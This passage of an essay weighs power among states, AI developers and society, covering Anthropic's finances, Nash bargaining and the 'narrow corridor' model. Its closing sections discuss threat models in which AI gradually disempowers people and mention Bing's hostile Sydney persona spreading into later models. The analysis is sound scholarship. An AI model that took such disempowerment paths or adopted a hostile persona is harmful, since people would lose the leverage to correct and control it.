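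Bremmer's best example came a year later, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. SpaceX sent satellite internet terminals within days and kept the country online. Months afterwards, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with naval drones. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused because he feared escalation. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), Bremmer sees this as a private person making decisions that presidents and defence ministers normally make.

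On this account, governments have let the skills relevant to AI move elsewhere. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in a Cambridge journal of international law, points out that the research behind models like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's annual count. The essay also finds government lawyers badly outmatched when applying existing competition and copyright law to technology companies. Segal adds that developers could set technical and safety standards first, leaving legislators to debate rules the industry already follows.

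The political economist Susan Strange drew a more general distinction between *relational* power, the ability to get another party to do something, and *structural* power, the ability to shape the conditions under which others must choose. She placed structural power in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. Whoever decides how credit works, for example, limits what every borrower can do without giving any of them an order. When Anthropic divided one model into a version for everybody and a version for approved organisations, it set the options a foreign health ministry had to choose from without having to argue with the ministry.

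*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies Strange's idea of structural power to AI and finds that power in control over finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards, cloud platforms and the design of regulation. Developers lack much of what is on this list. They are strong in knowledge, but other companies own most of the chips and much of the cloud, and states write the regulations. Strange's concept seems to fit better in countries without a frontier developer. Herrera's examples are Spain and Chile, which may use AI widely without controlling anything that makes it possible.

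Bremmer's critics can point to June 2026, when an order from Washington made two of the most capable models in the world unavailable by the next morning. Bremmer himself had granted in 2021 that technology companies "face constraints on their power to act". The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes that line and answers the question in its title with "Not really". The Ukrainian example is also unusual because Ukraine had no other satellite network to turn to, whereas the Department of War had other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic. According to jhallard, the leading models overtake one another every few weeks, so a government can usually find a near-equal. It therefore depends on frontier developers as a group far more than on any one of them, and their power over it would be much greater if they acted together.

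In reply, Bremmer has revised his account. He now thinks the trend he described has continued in a different form, with leading technology owners trying to capture the state instead of escaping it, because frontier technology cannot grow without state support and the rewards of steering public power have risen. Musk spent nearly $300 million on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and was then given sweeping authority over the federal administration. But *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that Musk's time in government was short, and a position that a president can end is a weak example of a company ruling a state. The revision also concedes a good deal, because owners would need to capture the state only if it had something they could not produce themselves.

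### Anthropic's accounts: power or dependence?

Money is the usual evidence of developers' power, and Anthropic's finances have been open to inspection since it began selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blames computing power bought at short notice and high prices, but also cites $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

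The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor guide to the health of the business because most of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The charge rises with the company's value, so investors' higher valuation of Anthropic increased its reported loss.

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments in the amended filing it published in November 2026. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, and the largest creditors are the chipmaker Broadcom (about $161 billion) and Google (about $121 billion), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the total before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

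Customers and investors could put pressure on Anthropic because, by rough arithmetic, it needs either growing sales or more money from investors. At the third-quarter rate, it takes in about $68 billion a year, close to what it owes suppliers over the next twelve months. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sale raised about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have about $500 billion to spend through the end of 2030, with $290 billion from customers and $211 billion from its reserves. After $447.5 billion of commitments, about $50 billion would remain for four years of wages and everything else. Expenses other than computing were about $5.6 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation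 charges, so the $50 billion would probably run out.

For the next two or three years, investors have little power over Anthropic, which has cash, few outside shareholders with real voting power and many people wanting to invest. OpenAI was in a weaker position. In the second quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. With losses that large, it has to keep its investors convinced.

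Anthropic depends on its customers collectively, but few of them can threaten it alone. Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, so if one buyer left, whether a bank or a government, it could sell that buyer's capacity to another. Competition limits this advantage. Nolan writes that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

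Large debts can also give a debtor some power over its creditors. Google and Amazon sell to Anthropic and own large stakes in it, and Nvidia, the chip maker, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November sale, so none of the three would gain from its failure. A government may also feel unable to let a developer fail if enough of the economy is tied to its contracts, which is why jhallard expects a rescue in the scenario above. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government guarantee for AI financing and later modified her comments, according to a brief item in The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Such a guarantee would show that the developer had power over the state, though the conditions attached would then reduce that power.

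### Each makes the other stronger

Bradford (2026) writes in *How technology is reshaping the world order* that technology companies have their own agendas but have become central assets for governments. If both are true, asking which side is winning may be a mistake. Singh and Reuel give one case for each of the four combinations in their scheme.

| Who acts | The other side gains power | The other side loses power |
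|---|---|---|
| State | The second Trump administration repeals an order on AI safety and opposes international rules | The European Union threatens large platforms with heavy fines |
| Company | DeepSeek's models serve Chinese government agencies and follow state censorship | Meta's platforms carry foreign interference in elections, and dissent inside Russia |

In the American case, the administration revoked its predecessor's AI safety order early in 2025, and its delegates argued against restrictive international regulation at a summit in Paris. The European case mostly concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires outside audits of the largest platforms and allows fines of up to 6% of their annual turnover. Hundreds of products and government services, including surveillance systems, use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to reports that Singh and Reuel cite. The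 models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

The case of Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the least convincing. Russian operators used its platform during the 2016 US election, but Meta did not set out to weaken the American state, and the evidence offered that the operation worked is a study of betting markets. In Russia, Meta's platforms helped people share news that the government wanted to suppress, until the government banned them in 2022. So Meta weakened two rival states, apparently without intending to. Singh and Reuel accept that intention is hard to establish. They also don't measure how much power shifts or trace how each side responds. They note that a company that helps a state with surveillance strengthens it at first, but may later leave it unable to govern without the company's technology.

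The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a more specific mechanism, which they named *weaponised interdependence* in a 2019 article. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone wants to connect where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut somebody off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their leading example is SWIFT, the system that most banks use to send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

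Singh and Reuel present the idea as a way in which companies make states vulnerable. In Farrell and Newman's own account, the power belongs mainly to a state. Companies build the hub for ordinary commercial reasons, and the state then uses it against people abroad. The state doesn't need the companies' agreement, and they may not benefit. Frontier models fit the chokepoint half of the idea well. Fried reports that in June 2026 a French government advisory council described the loss of access as the "kill switch" it had been warned about. The surveillance half would work through customers' requests. A developer that stores them has a record of what foreign ministries and companies are working on, and a court in its home country could order it to hand that record over.

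Using a chokepoint also gives everyone else a reason to find alternatives to it. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relations with developers, other countries may come to distrust American AI and adopt it more slowly. The state would then gain temporary power over foreigners, but the developer would lose customers and the hub that this power depends on would shrink.

*Silicon Empires*, a 2026 book by the political economist Nick Srnicek, looks at the interests inside each alliance. According to a review in Public Seminar, he separates companies by how they make money. Amazon invests in AI's physical infrastructure and charges rent for it, OpenAI builds the most advanced general models to attract a mass of users, and Google fits AI tools to particular industries. All of them need land, water, energy and minerals, and a state that will secure supplies abroad and override local opposition.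 Srnicek argues that this dependence on the state is why Silicon Valley gave up its attachment to free trade and small government.

However, the companies want different kinds of help. Nvidia gains from open trade because it sells chips everywhere, while OpenAI and similar start-ups gain from keeping foreign rivals short of chips. The second Trump administration banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China, lifted the ban, and then allowed sales of a more advanced chip that the Biden administration had blocked. Srnicek attributes such reversals to two groups of companies competing for influence over the government, whereas many observers attribute them to the president's character.

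The Chinese state also has an alliance with its technology companies, but on different terms. From late 2020 the government fined technology companies, refused mergers and stopped the finance company Ant Group from holding a record $34 billion share sale. It accepted financial losses to bring the sector under control. Srnicek thinks China's present emphasis on spreading AI through existing industries, rather than competing to build the most advanced systems, is due more to its shortage of advanced chips than to ideology.

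A critic could object that an account in which each side sometimes helps and sometimes hurts the other fits any outcome. This is a fair objection to the four-way table, which sorts events after they have occurred. It applies less to Srnicek's version, which implies that American chip policy should shift when, and only when, one group of companies gains influence over the administration. The Chinese crackdown is a harder problem for the mutual account, because it suggests that the alliance lasts only as long as the state wants it to. Defenders can rightly reply that partners may both gain from an arrangement and still be very unequal within it, but they then need a way to predict how the gains will be divided.

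### The Nash bargaining rule

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the value that two parties can create by agreeing. Each party gets the value of its outside option, which is what it would have without an agreement, plus half the *surplus*, which is the value of the agreement minus the two outside options combined. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions that he thought any reasonable settlement should meet, for instance that the parties waste nothing and that two parties in identical positions get the same. The equal split of the surplus applies where value can pass freely between the two, as with money.

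In a hypothetical example, a developer and a defence ministry are negotiating over a model for planning supply routes. An agreement is worth 100 in total. Without one, the developer can sell the same computing capacity to private customers for 40, and the ministry can use an older model worth 20 to it. The surplus from agreeing is therefore 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. Split equally, this gives each side 20 on top of its outside option, so the developer ends up with 60 and the ministry with 40.

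Now the ministry threatens to have the developer barred from selling to anyone, which would cut the developer's outside option to 0. The surplus grows to 80 and each side gets 40 of it, so the ministry ends up with 60 and the developer with 40, the reverse of their earlier shares. If carrying out the threat would also hurt the ministry, say because the older model comes from the same developer, the ministry's outside option might fall to 10. The surplus is then 90, and the developer gets 45 and the ministry 55.

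| | Developer's option | Ministry's option | Surplus | Developer gets | Ministry gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Threat that costs the ministry nothing | 0 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Threat that also hurts the ministry | 0 | 10 | 90 | 45 | 55 |

The parties reach agreement in all three cases, and nobody carries out the threat. The threat changes the split only by changing what each side would get without a deal. If *d* is the developer's outside option and *g* the ministry's, the developer gets 50 + (*d* − *g*)/2. Only the difference between the options matters, so a threat that would hurt both sides equally gains nothing. The ministry benefits as long as the threat would hurt the developer more than itself. If the ministry's own option fell to −20, perhaps because it would lose a battle, the split would return to 60 and 40, as it was before the threat.

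Much of the disagreement between the accounts is about these numbers. People who think states have the final say believe a government can push *d* towards zero while losing little itself. People who think developers hold more power believe *g* is already low, and that carrying out a threat would push it much lower, as in jhallard's scenario. Srnicek, and Singh and Reuel, draw attention to the value of an agreement, which was 100 above. If cheap electricity or a relaxed permit raises that value to 140 and leaves the outside options at 40 and 20, the developer gets 80 and the ministry 60. Each gains 20, but they still have opposed interests in every threat.

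The rule also explains why competition between developers is useful to a government. Suppose a rival offers the ministry a model worth 50 to it, while the developer's option stays at 40. The surplus falls to 10, so the developer gets 45 and the ministry gets 55. This is the same split as with the costly threat, but the ministry has not had to make one. If the two options add up to more than 100, there is no surplus to share and the parties should not make a deal. This may easily happen when a developer has more private demand than it can serve.

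Economists disagree about whether an outside option should count for this much. In 1986 Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that when two parties exchange offers over time, the outcome often depends on how each fares while the dispute continues. An option to walk away then matters only if it is better than the deal on the table. If neither side earned anything during the dispute, our developer and ministry would split the 100 equally, because neither would give up 50 for an outside option of 40 or 20. Threatening to ruin the developer's outside option after a breakdown would not change that split, but a measure that hurt the developer during the talks would. The exclusion of Anthropic and the June export control were both measures of this second kind.

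### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a threat would be carried out. In the case where carrying it out also hurts the ministry, the ministry would get 20 if it did nothing after talks failed and 10 if it went ahead, so a developer who saw this might refuse to give in. Nash dealt with this problem in 1953 by letting both parties commit to their threats in advance. Governments cannot bind themselves this way, so they rely on reputation. A ministry may punish one developer at a loss to itself to frighten the next, but this may equally teach investors and researchers to avoid military work.

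Companies have reputations to protect as well. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace its work on AI for safety and said, in a message printed by Hindustan Times, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Such a promise is easy to make on the day of a record share sale, but it makes a later concession more damaging because customers and staff will notice it. That can help the company in a negotiation.

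Law also changes the numbers. Suppose the ministry would lose nothing by barring the developer, but both sides believe a court has an even chance of blocking the ban. The developer's outside option is then worth 20 on average, the same as the ministry's, and they split the 100 equally. An independent judiciary therefore weakens a government's threats, and the lack of one may partly explain why Chinese developers gave way so quickly. But an independent judiciary also makes an agreement with the government worth more, since a court may hold the government to its promises.

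Some disputes do not fit the arithmetic because the parties cannot divide what they are arguing over. A developer that refuses to let its model select human targets cannot give up 45% of the refusal. It could accept money to drop the limit, or charge less in exchange for keeping it, but people who regard the limit as a matter of right may refuse any amount.

The largest omission is everyone outside the negotiation. Engineers may resign over a contract, and allied governments may start looking for other suppliers, so even the two parties' figures depend on what outsiders do. Those figures also leave out other people's losses. If the AI model is for surveillance, the people being watched lose something that is not part of the 100, and a quick and fair settlement between the government and the developer may leave them worse off than a quarrel would.

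## The argument that liberty needs a balance between state and society

A bargain between a government and a developer can leave out the rest of society, including the people they use the technology on. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where society is about as strong as the state, and where each grows stronger in response to the other.

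According to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu and Robinson follow John Locke in holding that liberty requires people to be free from violence and intimidation, and able to make choices without fear of unreasonable punishment or harsh social sanctions. A government can take that freedom away, but so can relatives and neighbours. Where no effective state exists, clans often keep the peace through strict customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the *cage of norms*. People need a state strong enough to free them from these customs, and the means to stop that state from oppressing them.

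Wang's *State-in-Society 2.0*, a review of recent theories of the state, describes the types of state that follow from this. Each is a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. A Despotic Leviathan is stronger than society and gives it no say. An Absent Leviathan is too weak to enforce law against custom. A Paper Leviathan looks like a state but has little power outside the main cities. The Shackled Leviathan is in the corridor, where a strong state faces a strong society. It stays there through the *Red Queen effect*, named after a race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. For example, when a government starts to tax incomes, people have a reason to organise over how it spends the money, and once they can check the spending, they may accept higher taxes.

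Countries can also leave the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson blame the fall of Weimar Germany partly on its big landowners. Industrialists and professionals could prosper in a democracy because their factories and skills were hard to take. Land is much easier to confiscate, so the landowners saw any gain for society as their own loss and preferred repression to compromise.

### The formal model

Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model the idea as a game between the elite, meaning whoever controls the state, and civil society. The elite builds up state capacity, *s*, which is close to Mann's infrastructural power. Society builds up its own capacity, *x*, which is its ability to organise and act together through votes, strikes, protests or even violence. Both capacities range from 0 to 1.

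The two sides fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if *s* is at least *x* plus a random number that stands for luck. This number is zero on average, and small values are more likely than large ones in either direction. The stronger side is therefore more likely to win, but it can lose.

A little extra capacity may well decide the contest when the sides are evenly matched, but it changes almost nothing for either side when one is far ahead. Acemoglu and Robinson write the value of extra capacity as *h*(*x* − *s*), a function that peaks when the two capacities are equal and falls symmetrically as the gap between them grows.

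Building capacity takes money and effort, and each further unit in a period takes more than the last. Capacity also wears out at a fixed rate, *δ*, so a side that invests less than *δ* gets weaker. A side whose capacity is below a threshold, *γ*, faces an extra cost that grows with the shortfall, because the first steps are the hardest. Before Britain could run an effective excise tax, it had to train, pay, supervise and station officers all over the country. Unions and campaigns also grow more easily once they have an organisation.

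Each side invests until the benefit of a little more capacity equals its cost:

*h*(*x* − *s*) = marginal cost of investing + shortfall below *γ*

Three stable outcomes follow. If the two sides start close together, both have strong reasons to invest, and both grow to the maximum capacity of 1, which gives an inclusive state. If the elite starts well ahead, society gains little by investing and falls further behind. Once society drops below the threshold, building capacity also becomes harder, and its capacity ends at 0. With no rival, the elite lets its own capacity settle between *γ* and 1, which gives a despotic state. If society starts well ahead, the same process happens with the roles reversed and produces a weak state. The inclusive state has more capacity than the despotic one because only competition makes the elite keep building.

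In the simplest version, total income is fixed, so these results come entirely from the contest. The three outcomes exist if both sides are impatient enough, but if both are very patient, only the inclusive state survives, because even a side that is far behind will invest to catch up. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic because ruling families die out or lose their states in war.

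### The same war in two countries

An example with invented numbers shows how the starting point matters. The benefit of extra capacity is 1 minus the gap between the two sides, the threshold is 0.5 and the wear is 0.2 per period. The marginal cost of investing is twice the amount invested, plus any shortfall below the threshold. Each side therefore invests (1 − gap − shortfall)/2, or nothing if that is negative, based on the capacities at the start of the period.

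Country A has a fairly strong society (0.5) and a weak state (0.2). Country B has a weak society (0.2) and a slightly stronger state (0.3). In each country, a threat of war may force the elite to build an army and a tax office, which adds 0.2 to the state's starting capacity. Each cell gives society's capacity first and the state's second, rounded to two decimals.

| | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Long run |
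|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, peace | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.13 | 0.73, 0 | 0.60, 0 (weak) |
| A, war | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.83 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 (inclusive) |
| B, peace | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.43, 0.65 | 0.58, 0.84 | 1, 1 (inclusive) |
| B, war | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.65 | 0.13, 0.73 | 0, 0.73 | 0, 0.60 (despotic) |

In country B at war, the gap between the state and society starts at 0.3 and society is 0.3 below the threshold, so society invests (1 − 0.3 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2, which only replaces what wears out. The state invests 0.35 and grows, which widens the gap. In the next period, society therefore invests too little to keep what it has.

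The same threat moved country A into the corridor, raising its state's long-run capacity from 0 to 1, and pushed country B out, cutting its state's long-run capacity from 1 to 0.6. The historian Charles Tilly's claim that war made the state would hold for A but not for B.

### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson match the three outcomes to three European cases. In 1291 men from the Swiss cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore to help each other, settle disputes by agreed rules and accept no outside judges. The cantons had assemblies and could raise an army together, and Habsburg pressure moved them towards a common government without destroying the assemblies.

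In Brandenburg-Prussia, representative bodies called the Estates also had real powers at first. In 1653 they granted the ruler, Frederick William, 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect it himself. He used the money to start a bureaucracy, then taxed without consent and had leading opponents arrested. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters. Montenegro fought the Ottomans continually, but its clans would not accept a central government. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, the clans revolted, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

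The most surprising prediction is that Switzerland should have had a more capable state than Prussia, which was famous for its army. Prussia collected about 5% of national income in tax in 1860. The Swiss central government collected only 1.8%, but the cantons collected much more. Acemoglu and Robinson found no figures for cantonal taxes at the time, so they used the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018 to estimate the Swiss total at about 10%. They may be right, but ratios from a century or more later are weak evidence for a central claim.

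It is also hard to judge where a country stands without looking at how things turned out. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) used four language models to score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade. The scores put most countries where the book does, but they put Zambia, which Songhori expected to be a Paper Leviathan, inside the corridor. Songhori then compared the scores with V-Dem, a database of expert ratings of political systems. Changes in society's power agreed fairly well for China (a correlation of 0.66) and less well for France (0.40), but for changes in the state's power the correlation was about zero in most countries. Songhori argues that this is because the V-Dem measure tracks control of territory, which barely changes once a state is established. That is plausible, but it leaves the state scores with no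 outside check. The models' training data also included V-Dem's ratings and probably the book, so even the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Wang objects that the theory relies too heavily on starting conditions. It describes China as continuously dominated by the state since the Qin dynasty, which leaves out the collapses and turning points that historians most want to explain.

### Artificial general intelligence and the corridor

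In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

A government can regulate only what it can observe. AGI could monitor every camera feed and payment in real time, which would cut the cost of enforcing the law and might make enforcement nearly total. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police officers usually let this pass, but software makes every case visible. Laws that people tolerate because officials apply them loosely could become oppressive if machines applied them fully. Easy access to information could also remove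 a reason for rulers to consult anyone. In a history that Wang reviews alongside *The Narrow Corridor*, the political scientist David Stasavage argues that early rulers shared power with assemblies partly because they did not know what their people produced.

The opposite danger is that AGI spreads faster among private groups than in government. These groups could use it to manipulate elections, create false identities, and set up financial structures too complicated for officials to follow. Billions of software agents acting for their users might overwhelm regulators. The state would keep its formal authority but lose much of its ability to govern.

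Bullock and colleagues follow the change through three levels of government, starting with the individual official's decisions. For now, they would let AI act alone only on simple, repetitive tasks and have it advise on the rest. AGI could take over decisions that need judgement, and some of those decisions might become fairer. For example, the US tax authority audits many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish a system as they would an official, and if many agencies use the same model, they could all repeat the same error.

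At the organisational level, AI agents could fill a ministry's existing posts, or one large system could replace the hierarchy and copy itself as the work required. Either could be faster and more consistent than a human bureaucracy. Bullock and colleagues worry most here about centralisation. Even if the system did exactly what its operators wanted, a few people could make decisions that now pass through thousands of officials.

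A citizen might have a "digital twin", a model of their views that votes or comments on policy in their place. If it were right 99% of the time, people could take part in far more decisions than they have time for, and elected representatives might mainly supervise the system. But the twins could be inaccurate or open to manipulation, and people might lose something of value by no longer taking part themselves.

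In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the last worry is more serious than Bullock and colleagues suggest. Society's capacity is its ability to organise, which people build by meeting, arguing and acting together. A million digital twins would give the government an excellent picture of public opinion, but they would not create any organisation that could resist the government.

Their remedies raise a similar problem. They recommend technology that protects privacy, research into how models reach their decisions, human oversight inside agencies, updated competition law, online platforms for public deliberation, and local trials of new institutions before a crisis makes them urgent. Most of these are sensible, but a government would have to impose most of them on itself. Acemoglu told MIT News that "true democracy and liberty don't originate from checks and balances" but from people mobilising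 to defend their freedoms. On that view, privacy technology is among the more promising remedies, because people can use it to organise without the state's permission.

Bullock and colleagues also say little about how AI might weaken society directly. They cite research finding that factory employment made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, which suggests that replacing workers would have the opposite effect. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, develops this argument. In an interview, Acemoglu doubted that liberal democracy could survive if 50% to 70% of people lost their work and felt dispensable (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

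### Where a frontier developer belongs

Bullock and colleagues keep the model's division into two players. They place everyone outside government among "non-state actors", so a frontier developer is in the same category as a charity or a group of insurgents.

A developer could belong with the elite, since the state gains capacity when a ministry buys its models. That classification fits a company that does whatever the government asks, but it does not fit Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use.

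Counting developers as part of society has a precedent. Wang notes that the political scientist Joel Migdal included huge foreign-owned companies among the social organisations that compete with weak states to set the rules people live by. A developer that resists a government order may protect other people's freedom along with its own. But society's capacity in the model is people's ability to act together, and a developer's growth does not help its users do this, so a country could have very powerful developers and a population that is no better organised than before.

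AI developers are a third party in this balance. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that large technology companies have taken over functions from both the state and civil society, such as setting norms for public speech and deciding who gets jobs or credit, mostly without a democratic mandate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers could build for their own use cyberweapons and intelligence tools that only states have had until now.

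Whether developers have enough independent power for this depends on how easily others can replace them. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) that they are easy to replace, because many American companies already use free models that may be only nine months behind the best. Acemoglu guesses there is a roughly 30% chance that most of the profit will go to chip makers or to companies that build applications. In that case a developer would be more like an electricity supplier than a rival to the state. Acemoglu still worries that the present approach, in which one model draws on all available data, tends to centralise power, and he thinks freedom needs decentralisation.

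If developers are a third player, the state can borrow capacity it has not built. Suppose that in country B, at peace, a developer lends the state 0.2 of capacity for one period and then withdraws it. The state starts the next period at 0.45, the same as without the loan, but society starts at 0.20 instead of 0.30, because the wider gap between state and society discouraged people from organising. With these invented numbers, that drop is enough to make country B despotic in the long run. A developer's right to withdraw its model may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

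A loan to society could have the opposite effect if, for example, a union used an AI model to organise members across many workplaces. The developer would then influence the balance by choosing whom to serve and at what price, even if it had no political aims. The theoretical model also assumes that the winner takes everything. With three players, two can combine against the third and share the gains. An evenly matched state and society could therefore both lose ground to a developer, or either could join with it against the other.

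### Elites who link state and society

Wang's main objection to Acemoglu and Robinson is that state and society are often not separate enough to compete. The people who run a state have ties to society through their families, home regions and business partners, and private groups often do the state's work. Elon Musk, who owned large companies while he held authority over the federal administration, would be hard to assign to either side.

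Wang therefore looks at how national elites connect to local groups and to each other. In a *star* network, elites have ties to groups across the country and to one another. They want a strong central state because it is the cheapest way to serve scattered groups, and they are united enough to restrain the ruler. His examples are the great clans of Tang China, linked by marriage, and the Norman lords of England. In a *bowtie* network, as in medieval France, each part of the elite has ties only to its own region, so it prefers to provide services locally, and the ruler can play one part off against another. In a *ring* network, as in China after the Opium Wars, the elite has lost its ties to local groups, which look after themselves while the state decays.

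Rulers thus face a trade-off between a strong state and their own safety, because a united elite makes the state stronger than a divided one does but is also more able to overthrow the ruler. Wang developed the scheme mainly for premodern societies and says that modern ones need more research. AI might weaken both this trade-off and the one Mann saw between despotic and infrastructural power, because it could let a ruler reach the population without well-connected nobles or officials.

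The ruler would still depend on whoever supplied and maintained the systems. Developers have customers everywhere, which gives them something like the reach of a star network. But selling subscriptions does not make developers agents for their customers in the way that Wang's elites are agents for the groups they are tied to. Developers also compete with one another for government contracts, so a ruler could divide them more easily than the Tang emperors could divide families that had intermarried for generations.

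## The argument that AI could end people's leverage over institutions

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, society is strong when people organise. But even people who never join anything have some leverage over those in charge, because employers need their work, shops need their custom and governments need their taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and that AI could remove it. Companies, ministries and individuals would replace people with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost, until people had little influence over the institutions they live under. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

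### Two kinds of control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, which people exercise on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting, from implicit control, which they have because institutions need them. A government that relies on income tax benefits from a skilled workforce, so it has a reason to build schools even where nobody can vote. Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

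Much explicit control over institutions also depends on their need for people's work and cooperation. A strike, for example, works only if the employer loses money while the strikers are out. Even an election result takes effect only because officials and soldiers act on it.

Pensioners complicate this argument. Most no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, so people can evidently keep some influence through votes alone. But pensioners are a minority, younger people expect to grow old too, and human judges and police still protect pensioners' right to vote. Nobody knows whether votes would give people as much influence if almost nobody worked.

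### Economy, culture and state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has been around 60% for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of the results. A café serves its customers well because they have money, and most of them have money because they work. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic but needs a person to decide what to calculate, while AI could do both.

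Employers also have other reasons to switch to AI. They pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for software, and they can copy it at once, whereas a person takes years to train. Expecting automation can also hasten it, because students and companies stop investing in the skills for a job if they think AI will soon do it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that competition with AI could lower the human standard, which forecasters usually treat as fixed, so AI would overtake people sooner.

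At first, people could grow richer while directing less and less of the economy. Later they might have to compete with AI systems for land and energy, and necessities could become too expensive for them. Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a path, based on economists' simulations, in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages are only weak evidence against the argument, which makes the argument harder to test.

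The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what circulates, that limit on harmful ideas would be gone. The example given is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case is weak evidence about a culture that doesn't need people. A better comparison is with Indigenous peoples in North America, who have modern tools for making and sharing traditional art, and whose cultures are in some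 ways livelier than ever, but who have little influence over the states they live in.

People have leverage over a state because it needs them to pay taxes, fight and administer the law, and they can refuse. Even autocrats need people to staff the secret police. AI could supply much of the revenue, do much of the work, and help governments predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

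### Why one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, so a healthy part of society won't necessarily correct a failing one. Voters might make the state restrain companies, but companies can also influence voters and the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would have more money to spend in this way, and a strong interest in keeping the law favourable.

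Attempts to fix the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a government that does not depend on them. Similarly, a state with powers to protect the public from manipulative AI content would have more control over what voters hear about the state itself.

People could lose their leverage over institutions without any central cause, because the same incentives operate everywhere at once. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. The argument depends mostly on strong competition, because without it people could decide to keep certain jobs and decisions for themselves.

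### The intelligence curse

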